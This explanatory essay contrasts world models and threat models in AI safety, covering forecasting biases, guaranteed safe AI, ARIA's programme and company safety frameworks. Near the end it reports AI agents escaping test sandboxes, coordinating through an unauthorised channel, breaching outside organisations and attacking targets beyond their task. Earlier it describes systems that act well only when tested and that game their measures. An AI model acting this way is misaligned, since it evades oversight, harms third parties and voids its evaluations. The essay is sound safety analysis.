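Sending all six north is better than splitting them by £10,000 per bad parcel if the parcels arrive at random, but splitting them is better by £20,000 if an opponent picks the weaker depot. A service that plans for an opponent who doesn't exist will therefore suffer more damage from ordinary bad parcels.

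### Point by point

| | World model | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What will probably happen if we do this? | Which harms must we prevent, and who or what could cause them? |
| Scope | Whatever affects the predictions | The adversaries and routes the defender has taken on |
| What it may omit | Details that barely change the predictions | Harms that someone else handles or that no promise covers |
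| Probabilities | Needed to compare plans | Useful for setting priorities, unnecessary for a guarantee |
| Worse error | A false prediction | A missed route to harm |
| How people find it wrong | They compare predictions with outcomes | They find a harmful route it left out |

A depot manager who uses a world model to plan staffing can leave out smugglers if they are too rare to affect the totals. The security team can leave careless senders out of its threat model, even if they send nearly all the bad parcels, because another team deals with them. The manager decides what to omit by how much it affects the prediction, while the security team decides by who is responsible for it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, points out that an agent may need a detail to choose a safe action even if that detail has no effect on the predicted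 reward.

Errors in a world model can cause problems in either direction. If the manager predicts too many bad parcels, inspectors sit idle, and if she predicts too few, queues build up. In a threat model, including a route that nobody would use wastes some money, but omitting one that somebody would use can make every other defence useless. A longer list is not always better, though, because time spent on one route is taken from the others.

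It is harder to find out that a threat model is wrong than that a world model is. To test the manager's world model, inspectors can open a random sample of parcels on lane 7. If 1 in 500 is bad, the model was wrong about that lane. To test a threat model, they also need to know how a smuggler succeeded. Suppose the depot promises that a smuggler who doesn't know the day's draw has a 5 per cent chance of getting through. If such a smuggler gets through half the time, the promise was false, and the fault may lie in how inspectors make the draw. If the smuggler bribed a clerk, the promise still holds, but the threat model was too narrow to protect the depot.

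A year without incidents is weak evidence for a threat model, since nobody records a parcel that got through unnoticed. The depot can hire someone to look for routes the threat model missed. If that person finds one, the threat model was incomplete. If not, the depot has learned only that this person couldn't find one in the time available.

### Is a threat model just part of a world model?

Smugglers are part of the world, so a complete world model would include them. It would predict how many there are, what they know and how they respond when inspectors change their routine. A threat model then seems to be only the part of a world model that deals with enemies, and separating the two seems to add nothing.

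The two-depot example gives this objection some support. Suppose a fraction q of bad parcels come from an opponent who always picks the weaker depot, and the rest arrive at random. The expected damage is then £70,000 + £30,000 × q if all six inspectors go north, and £80,000 whatever q is if they are split, so splitting them is better when q is above one third. A customs service that knew q could choose by expected damage alone, without considering the greatest damage separately.

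The objection is largely right about threat models that describe a causal path to harm. DeepMind's 2022 consensus, for example, includes claims about how companies will train powerful AI systems and how those systems will behave. Evidence can count for or against each claim, so these claims belong in a world model. But a world model doesn't determine which outcomes count as harm. The warehouse robot's best plan changed under a 20-point penalty for dropping a parcel, although its world model stayed the same.

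The objection fails for threat models that set the scope of a promise. Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that a watch is waterproof down to 50 metres. The manufacturer is limiting the guarantee, not predicting how deep the owner will dive. A leak at 30 metres would make the guarantee false, but a leak at 60 metres would not, because the guarantee doesn't cover that depth. Likewise, showing that nobody controls every message on a network would not refute Dolev and Yao's proofs.

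Two people can agree on every prediction and still need different threat models. The managers of a book depot and a medicine depot may have the same beliefs about smugglers, but the medicine depot's manager has more reason to pay for a defence against bribed clerks. Conversely, two customers who disagree about how common smugglers are can rely on the same guarantee.

Defenders often choose the scope of a promise by predicting which attackers will come, and a promise that ignores likely attackers is of little use. But the prediction is a reason for making the promise, not part of its content. If the prediction is wrong, the promise still covers what it covered before.

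Threat models often mix predictions and promises. The school's threat model for its exam questions described the pupil as having "up to £600 to spend". This could be an estimate of what pupils can afford or a limit on what the cabinet is meant to withstand. A pupil who turned out to have £900 would prove the estimate wrong but not the limit, although the school should probably raise the limit. The writer should state which one it is, because readers can't tell from the number.

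### Reading a threat model as a forecast

A threat model can describe an unlikely route to harm in convincing detail. Suppose a smuggler's plan has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole plan then has only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding (0.8⁵), but a reader who finds every step likely may conclude that the plan will probably work.

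Conversely, a reader can underestimate the risk from a list of unlikely routes by dismissing each one separately. If ten independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, so the list as a whole is more likely to lead to harm than the five-step plan. This figure assumes that the routes are independent. The chance could be as low as 5 per cent if all ten require the same dishonest clerk, and it is 50 per cent if no two of them can occur together.

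Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that a plausible story can distort even professional forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both the suspension and an invasion. But the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 per cent for the suspension.

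Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the invasion gave people a cause for the suspension. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are, and the first judgment raises the second. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody openly contradicted themselves. Most people who read a threat model likewise see one detailed scenario, without a shorter version to compare it with.

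*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90 per cent red, which has a 48 per cent chance, to a bet on a single draw with a 50 per cent chance. But they preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10 per cent red, which has a 52 per cent chance. People seem to start from the probability of one step and adjust it too little. They therefore overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when every step must succeed, and underestimate the risk that a complex system will fail when any one of many faults could stop it.

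DeepMind's reviewers suspected the opposite bias in Carlsmith's six-part argument. Both concerns can be right, because the forecasters in Istanbul judged a whole story at once, while Carlsmith multiplied separate estimates. A forecaster can expose both errors by estimating the whole and the parts separately and then explaining any difference.

The way a threat model divides up the possibilities also affects how likely they seem. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposed that people usually judge an event more probable when its description lists the specific ways it could happen. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this idea, known as unpacking, on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who all read about the same patient with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above",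 which they put at 50 per cent on average. The others, whose list named three more diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31 per cent with the shorter list to 16 per cent with the longer one.

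A threat model that describes two routes and groups the rest as "other" may lead its readers to underrate the routes it doesn't describe. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into parts and comparing possibilities described in similar detail. But naming a possibility can also make people overrate it. They asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a heart-attack patient who would have exactly one of four outcomes, and each physician estimated the probability of one of them. The average probabilities added up to 164 per cent, and all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. A security team that lists 30 detailed threats may therefore alarm its managers more than the evidence justifies. However, a description that lists only atypical cases can make an event seem less likely.

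Unpacking can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues also described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. Both versions of the description said that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32 per cent did. The threats spelled out in a threat model may influence a company's choice of defences in the same way.

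Scenarios are still useful despite these findings. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. For those purposes, a threat model only has to describe something close to what Katzav called a real possibility. Anyone who wants the outcome's probability has to estimate it separately, including the routes to it that the scenario leaves out.

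### Treating average-case tests as proof against an adversary

The opposite mistake is to take good results in ordinary conditions as evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker. Suppose an auditor puts 1,000 bad parcels on lanes chosen at random. The inspectors will find about 950 of them whether they always skip lane 7 or skip a lane drawn at random each day. But a well-informed smuggler will always get past the first procedure and will get past the second only 5 per cent of the time. A larger audit would measure the 95 per cent detection rate more precisely but would not reveal this difference.

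In his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, Schneier attributes much bad security to designers who are so busy making a system work that they don't notice how someone could make it fail. He gives the example of a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. Most buyers would see a way to get ants for themselves, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address. In another example, a car dealership handed over a serviced car to a customer who gave only her last name. The procedure worked well for customers, but a thief who knew the name could have used it to take the car.

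Schneier contrasts this way of thinking with good engineering, which he describes as thinking about how to make things work. In a comment under Schneier's essay, a reader called Fred P objected that good engineering also requires thinking about failures. This criticism is fair, since planning for storms, rust and overloaded lorries is part of designing a bridge well.

Unlike a storm, an attacker looks for the weakest point. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue about software, one character argues that a system is much harder to keep out of strange states when something is selecting for those states than when they arise only by accident. Such a search may reach states that the designer never imagined. The character adds that a system with no way to misbehave would be safe however clever its opponent was. An engineer who has planned for every common accident may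 still have left the system vulnerable to a combination of events that would almost never happen by chance but that an attacker can arrange.

Thinking like an attacker helps people find routes to harm, but it doesn't show how likely those routes are. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an expedition that seems extremely dangerous because its planners can vividly imagine many difficulties. How easily they imagine a disaster may have little to do with its probability. An undertaking can also seem too safe because nobody has thought of some of its dangers. Schneier suspects that this way of thinking is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, so a company can't assume that its staff will learn it from a course. His essay relies mostly on examples and does not test whether people who think this way build safer systems.

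Wang and colleagues apply the distinction to tests of learned world models. They hold that evidence that a model withstands random corruption of its data can't count as evidence that it withstands an adaptive adversary, who changes tactics in response to the defence. They also classify a test as non-adaptive if it uses a fixed attack on a fixed defence. An auditor at the depot would run a non-adaptive test by sending every test parcel down lane 3. Even if the inspectors found every parcel, they wouldn't know whether they could catch a smuggler who tries a different lane each week.

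To test the depot against the smuggler in its threat model, the auditor would have to give the tester the smuggler's assumed knowledge and budget, and let the tester change lanes after each failure. The result would not measure how many bad parcels normally get through, because a tester who gets parcels through lane 7 every time is deliberately unlike the average sender. The depot would need a separate test to measure that.

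### A threat model for learned world models

Attackers can target an AI system's learned world model. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) presents a threat model for this, with five types of attacker.

| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | Knowledge of the system | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The whole system | Complete | Control what the system does |
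| Grey-box | Queries to the system | Partial | Copy the model or make the system perform worse |
| Black-box | Sensors and other inputs | None | Bring about an unsafe state |
| Insider | Training process and stored data | Complete | Plant a lasting fault |
| Supply-chain | Data or models from outside suppliers | Partial | Bias a model that others build on |

In this work, the world model is the thing that needs protecting, and the threat model describes who might attack it. Parmar also measures the two kinds of risk differently. What he calls representational risk is

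R = average of D(P*, P) over the states and actions the system meets in use

Here P* gives the true probabilities of what happens next, and P gives the world model's. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P* and P assign to the same event. Suppose the warehouse robot's model puts the chance of dropping a parcel on a wet floor at 20 per cent when the true chance is 40 per cent, and is right about everything else. D is then 0.2 on a wet floor and 0 elsewhere. If the robot drives over a wet floor in 1 per cent of its actions, R is 0.002.

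An opponent who can spill water wherever the robot goes could raise R to 0.2 without changing the model. R averages over one distribution of situations, so a low value is reassuring only if nobody can change that distribution. Parmar notes that R is high when the system often encounters situations that were rare in its training, which can happen with or without an opponent.

Parmar limits how large a change an attacker can make to the world model's input and considers the most damaging change within that limit, rather than assigning probabilities to what the attacker does. He then divides the resulting error in the world model by the error in a similar system that has no memory. A ratio above 1 means the world model's memory makes the damage worse. He calls an attack persistent if the ratio stays well above 1 after the first step.

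In 200 simulated trials on a small network, the ratio was 2.26 at the first step, 1.01 at the second and 0.02 at the fifth. By Parmar's definition, this attack was not persistent, although he argues that early errors matter because planning depends on them. The attack also changed the system's total reward of −0.51 by only about 0.001. A second design, which included randomness, had a ratio of 0.65 at the first step, so its memory reduced the damage. In a limited check on DreamerV3, a working system, the ratio was below 0.03. Extra training against such attacks lowered the first network's initial ratio from 2.26 to 0.92. The damage therefore depended heavily on the design, but these tests were too small to show how vulnerable a robot or a self-driving car would be.

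Wang and colleagues separate the two kinds of risk more systematically. For attacks, they ask researchers to state the adversary's aim, access, knowledge and budget, when in the system's life the attack takes place, and whether the adversary can adapt. For failures without an adversary, they ask for the conditions of use, such as how the test data differ from the training data and how reliable the sensors are. The attack details set the limits of A in the formula for greatest loss, and the conditions of use help establish P in the formula for expected loss.

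A world model that engineers use for safety checks needs its own threat model. According to *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, world models can help predict and block dangerous actions, but they also give attackers new targets when people trust them as safety checkers. If an attacker can make the world model predict a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, that action may be approved.

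If the AI system itself is the adversary, its world model is one of the adversary's abilities. Parmar describes a system that estimates the probability that someone is testing it, behaves as its designers want when that probability is high, and pursues a different goal when it is low. He thinks advanced systems increasingly meet the conditions for such behaviour, but his experiments do not test this. If a system could reliably tell tests from normal use, its good behaviour in tests would be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

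## How safety arguments use the two together

A safety argument gives reasons to believe that a system won't cause unacceptable harm. Some arguments start from a world model and are meant to prove that the system's actions will stay within stated limits. Others start from a threat model and are meant to show that the system can't cause certain harms, or that safeguards would prevent them. In practice, each kind uses elements of the other. A proof has to allow for adversaries, and a company that relies on safeguards has to predict how people and AI systems will behave.

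### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems used where failures are dangerous should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. They doubted that tests alone could justify enough confidence. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

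The proposal has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen in the outside world if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification defines exactly which effects are acceptable by scoring each combination of a policy and a world model from 0 to 1. The verifier calculates that score or proves a limit on it, and the output takes effect only if the result is acceptable.

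Take the warehouse robot again. Its chance of dropping the parcel is 5 per cent in a fast stage and 1 per cent in a slow one, or 40 and 5 per cent if the floor is wet, as it is in the second stage on one day in five. Suppose the specification allows at most an 8 per cent chance of a drop per trip, and the robot proposes to drive the first stage fast and the second slowly. The verifier calculates the chance of a drop as

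1 − 0.95 × (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.067

and approves the plan. It rejects a plan to drive both stages fast, which has a 16.4 per cent chance of a drop.

If the verifier checks each of the robot's plans, nobody has to prove anything about the numbers inside the AI system that produced them. This partly answers an objection in Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which points out that even a small AI system contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

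The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. Suppose the warehouse changes its floor polish, and the robot now drops parcels in 10 per cent of fast stages on a dry floor. The approved plan then has an 11.6 per cent chance of a drop, which breaks the specification even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. For world models, the lowest level is having none, which leaves the assumptions hidden in the training data. Higher levels include, in ascending order, simulators that nobody can inspect, models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics. The top level also has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A proof that a program never requests a speed above two metres per second could reach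 this level, but a proof that the robot never injures anyone could not, because injury depends on where people are and what a collision does to them.

The specification can be as hard to write as the world model. Designers often replace a vague idea such as "harm" with something they can measure, and an AI system may game the measure, as the robot does when it scans the same parcel over and over. If the robot's specification counted only the drops that a sensor recorded, a plan that blocked the sensor would pass.

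### When nobody can give a probability

In the robot's world model, the floor is wet on one day in five. But the floor may be wet because someone has mopped it, and the engineers may have no good basis for predicting when people mop. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known probabilities.

In the formal version of the proposal, the world model can return a set of probability distributions instead of just one. The verifier then has to check the plan against every distribution in the set. The table gives the highest chance of a drop for three versions of the robot's world model.

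| Plan | Wet on exactly 20% of days | Wet on 10 to 30% of days | No assumption about how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, then fast | 16.4% | 19.7% | 43.0% |
| Fast, then slow | 6.7% | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Slow, then fast | 12.9% | 16.3% | 40.6% |
| Slow, then slow | 2.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

With a limit of 8 per cent, the plan "fast, then slow" passes in the first two columns but fails in the third. Only the slowest plan passes in all three. It gives the engineers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the cleaners' habits, but it makes the robot slower.

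Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list the ways a person might behave and that the verifier check the plan against each of them, because an accurate model of human behaviour would probably be too complicated for anyone to understand. Defenders use the same worst-case reasoning against an adversary. The last column of the table is the same whether a cleaner or a saboteur wets the floor.

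A world model can include a threat model. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system translates software from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same job as the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model includes a threat model of what an attacker can and can't do.

A longer list of possible behaviours makes the guarantee more trustworthy but leaves fewer plans that pass. If the model allows for a worker who knocks the parcel off the robot, no plan passes. The engineers then have to assume that workers won't do this or put up a barrier to prevent it.

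### The gap between the model and the world

A set of possibilities helps only if the truth lies within it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for the chance that it doesn't. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a plan provably satisfies the specification for n steps within the model, then it satisfies the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

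(1 − ε)ⁿ

As with long predictions, small errors add up over many steps, so guarantees over short periods are much stronger. The paper suggests approving a system for a limited time and then checking it again.

The hard part is estimating ε. Engineers could compare predictions with outcomes on ordinary days, but ε may be much higher for the plans the system proposes, because a planner can exploit its model's errors, as the Doom-playing agent did.

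The proposal therefore includes a monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model predicted and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two differ. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor checks that assumption. One sceptic objected that monitoring would be pointless if the proposal's advocates really believed they had a guarantee. That is unfair to the method, but it is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", which may suggest to a buyer that nothing is left to check. A monitor also helps only if the backup can still prevent the harm, for example by stopping a robot on a wet floor. The backup can't undo the effect of a message that has already persuaded someone.

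Andrew Dickson's general objection to such proofs, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that they apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain kinds of internal fault in the program, but it could not show that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would keep working. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to 40 per cent.

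Nora Ammann, who contributed to the proposal and now runs a research programme based on it, has replied that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a machine will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and that limit may be all the specification needs. She adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

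Her reply works for quantities that engineers know how to bound. It doesn't settle the matter, because engineers can only bound the causes that somebody has thought to include, and Dickson's figures show that most failed Mars missions failed for reasons outside the software.

### Models of people and societies

According to Dickson, the most serious AI threats all eventually involve people, whose bodies and minds nobody can model in enough detail. One of his examples is proving that a newly made piece of DNA is harmless. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells and an illness can last for years.

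Ammann again proposes an easier check. To show that a virus can't infect people, a checker might only have to show that it can't enter human cells, without predicting the course of an illness. Such a check would also reject some useful medical treatments, just as the strictest version of the robot's model rejects a plan that is usually safe. A reader of Dickson's essay similarly objected that Dickson had attacked a much broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make, since their examples include machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. But the narrower check still assumes that the model covers every way into a cell, and only experiments can support that biological claim.

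There is no obvious equivalent for minds. Sceptics asked Ammann how anyone could list everything a persuasive AI system might lead a person to do, or write a specification that rules out manipulation. She accepts that the method doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Nor does it suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses.

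That concession makes the proposal more credible but less ambitious. Critics had complained that its advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when arguing that the proposal is feasible, but about powerful general AI when arguing that it is necessary. According to Ammann, a proof could protect a power station from an AI system that attacks it, but could not show that a general-purpose assistant is safe to talk to.

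Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if the most dangerous AI systems are possible, good enough world models should be possible too. Such systems could reliably carry out complicated plans, which they could do only in a world regular enough to model. But a verifier's task is harder than an attacker's, because its model has to hold for every plan it might approve. An attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, and people don't need to be able to read its model.

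Hatfield-Dodds thinks the approach moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people did threat modelling and asked directly what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen. He is right that a proof adds no evidence for its assumptions, but it can rule out combinations of steps that people listing threats would miss, such as Zoe's attack on the double encryption. Threat modelling is a good way to choose the assumptions for a proof, which can then show what follows from them.

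### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal, has developed a version in which an AI system learns the world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system "Scientist AI". It would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it as a guardrail by asking how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

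Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and the guardrail has three theories about the pipes.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The pipes are sound | 90% | 0.1% |
| The pipes are worn | 9% | 1% |
| One pipe has a hidden blockage | 1% | 60% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.8 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the guardrail allows the action. In earlier work, Bengio and others studied more cautious rules, based on the most alarming theory that is still plausible. If such a rule counted any theory with a probability of at least 1 per cent as plausible, it would reject the action because of the possible blockage. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it would allow the action.

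A system that kept only its best theory would put the risk at 0.1 per cent, an eighth of the average. Keeping several theories therefore guards against a common failing of machine learning systems, being confidently wrong in new situations. Exact calculations over all possible theories would take far too much computing power, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a neural network could approximate them, and the approximation should improve with longer training. Unless such a world model passes further checks, they rank it below one that experts have fully audited.

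This method needs a probability for every theory, which a list of possible behaviours does not. If none of the theories includes a fault that the plant has, the calculated risk can be far too low. The guardrail also doesn't make the specification easier, because somebody still has to define harm.

### What has become of ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. The programme started in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It aimed to show that AI systems could safely run things such as supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

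Both aims have since changed. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this work went into tools for writing and checking formal models. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

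ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects instead. One of the programme's original hypotheses was that high-risk AI with both civilian and military uses might not become openly available, and the page says rapid progress had falsified it. So a programme about explicit world models had to change course partly because it was wrong about how AI companies would behave, which its formal models don't cover.

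The published results are still modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described and looked for uses of AI that could be safe and valuable. The strongest evidence that verified systems can resist attack comes from HACMS, an older American military programme whose verified software withstood sustained attempts to hack real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Verifying the software was slow and became much harder as the software grew, but Ammann is betting that AI systems can now do most of that work.

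The move to cybersecurity is a partial concession to the critics. A program is already a system of symbols, so the gap between the model and its target is smaller than for a virus or a crowd. Ammann still intends to move to physical systems as the tools improve. She also expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check with particular care.

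### Are learned world models good enough to rely on?

Engineers who can't write a world model by hand may want to use a learned one, but would need a way to tell whether it is good enough. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. One early benchmark, VBench, measures how good a generated video looks and how smoothly it moves, but not whether it obeys the laws of physics. Newer benchmarks test physical common sense or performance on robot tasks, but the brief warns that a model can score highly on them and still reason poorly about physics.

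The brief reviews benchmarks and doesn't run new tests, so its conclusion is an expert judgment. One of its authors, Fei-Fei Li, runs a company that sells world models, so its criticism of how people evaluate them is more credible.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a risk of using the same learned model for both training and testing. Suppose a model underestimates how easily cars skid in the rain. A self-driving car trained in that model learns to drive too fast in the rain, and it still scores well if its developers test it in the same model. A proof has the same weakness if the planner and the verifier share a world model, because an error that makes a bad plan look attractive also makes it look safe. The brief recommends that regulators keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist, and that independent evaluators choose the test conditions as well as run the tests.

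### From a threat model to a safeguard

AI companies mostly rely on a different kind of argument, which links each serious threat to a decision about what to build or release. It starts with a threat model, such as one in which an attacker uses an AI system to break into well-defended computers. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the system would make that threat much worse. It chooses tests to show whether the system has reached the threshold, and decides which safeguards the system needs if it has.

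In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a "Critical" one could open up new routes. Severe harm meant death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first system to reach Critical. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to its full abilities.

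The company argues that a system below a threshold can't cause the harm, but once a system is above it, the company has to argue that the safeguards will hold. A system can come close to a threshold without crossing it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that without safeguards, the system could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to do harm, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

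The two arguments need different tests. Testers can show that a system lacks an ability only by trying hard to bring it out, since a weak attempt would make the system look safer than it is. To show that a safeguard works, they have to attack it as the adversary in the threat model would.

A framework also has to specify what happens if the safeguards aren't good enough. Anthropic used to promise that it would then pause development. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise for cases where the company has no significant lead over a competitor. Whether this change makes the world safer depends on what competitors would do during a pause, and predicting that requires a world model.

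### How likely, how soon and how large

A threshold is supposed to mark the point where a system makes matters much worse, so the company has to predict what would happen without the system. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, compared AI systems with search engines and textbooks. If an attacker can already get the same help from a textbook, the system adds little risk.

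Suppose that 200 criminal groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, that 1 per cent of them succeed without AI, and that each success causes £50 million of damage. The expected total is two successes and £100 million of damage a year. If 100 of the groups use an AI system that raises their chance of success to 4 per cent, the expected total rises to five successes and £250 million of damage, so the system adds £150 million of expected damage a year.

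Now suppose the company adds a safeguard that blocks 90 per cent of harmful requests in tests. If each group asks once, only ten groups get help, and the added damage falls to £15 million. But if each group can try 20 times, with an independent 10 per cent chance each time, its chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The added damage is then £132 million, so the safeguard prevents very little.

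The world model provides the number of groups, their chances of success and the size of the damage. The threat model covers whether the groups can keep trying, which here changes the answer almost ninefold. Blocking an account after three refused requests may reduce the risk more than raising the detection rate from 90 to 95 per cent, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

Companies also have to predict how soon a system will reach a threshold, because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI's systems went from High to Critical for cyberattacks in about seven months. A company that needed a year to prepare for Critical would have had to start well before its systems reached High. It would have had to rely on a forecast like those from METR's trend, which gave very different dates depending on the data used.

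### The incidents of July and August 2026

Tests of dangerous abilities also rest on assumptions, and some of those assumptions failed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and data for people to download.

The set-up depended on the assumption that the agents could not reach outside systems or communicate with one another. METR, which investigated the incident independently, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

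Engineers who design a hacking test usually have in mind a human attacker who might later misuse the system. In this test, the agents were the adversary, and the barriers around them were what security engineers call a trusted component, one that everything else depended on. OpenAI also could not have counted on noticing such an attack in time. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI later put a two-week pause on training its latest systems for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

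Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its AI systems had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which were apparently designed on the assumption that everything the systems could reach was part of the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

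The two cases seem to be different kinds of mistake. Anthropic's was closer to an error in a world model, because the company was wrong about what its test environment was connected to, and an inspection could have corrected that. OpenAI's looks more like a gap in a threat model, because checking each agent's barriers separately would not have revealed what hundreds of agents could do together. Someone would first have had to think of cooperation between agents as a route to harm.

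OpenAI's added precautions didn't end the problem. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause its other work in which its most capable systems use tools.

A safer way to check whether an agent will stay within its task is to simulate the outside world as well. The UK AI Security Institute did this with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the system attacked targets outside its task, without being told to, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier system, GPT-5.6 Sol. These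 results show that a test designer can't assume an agent will stay within its task, though they don't show how often the public version would do the same, because that version has its filters on.

ARIA's new cybersecurity projects include work on containing AI agents. A proof that agents cannot escape a container would need a world model of the computers and their connections, and a threat model in which many agents work together to get out. The proof would still fail if someone connected a cable that the world model left out, so the engineers would also need a monitor that checks the connections during the test.
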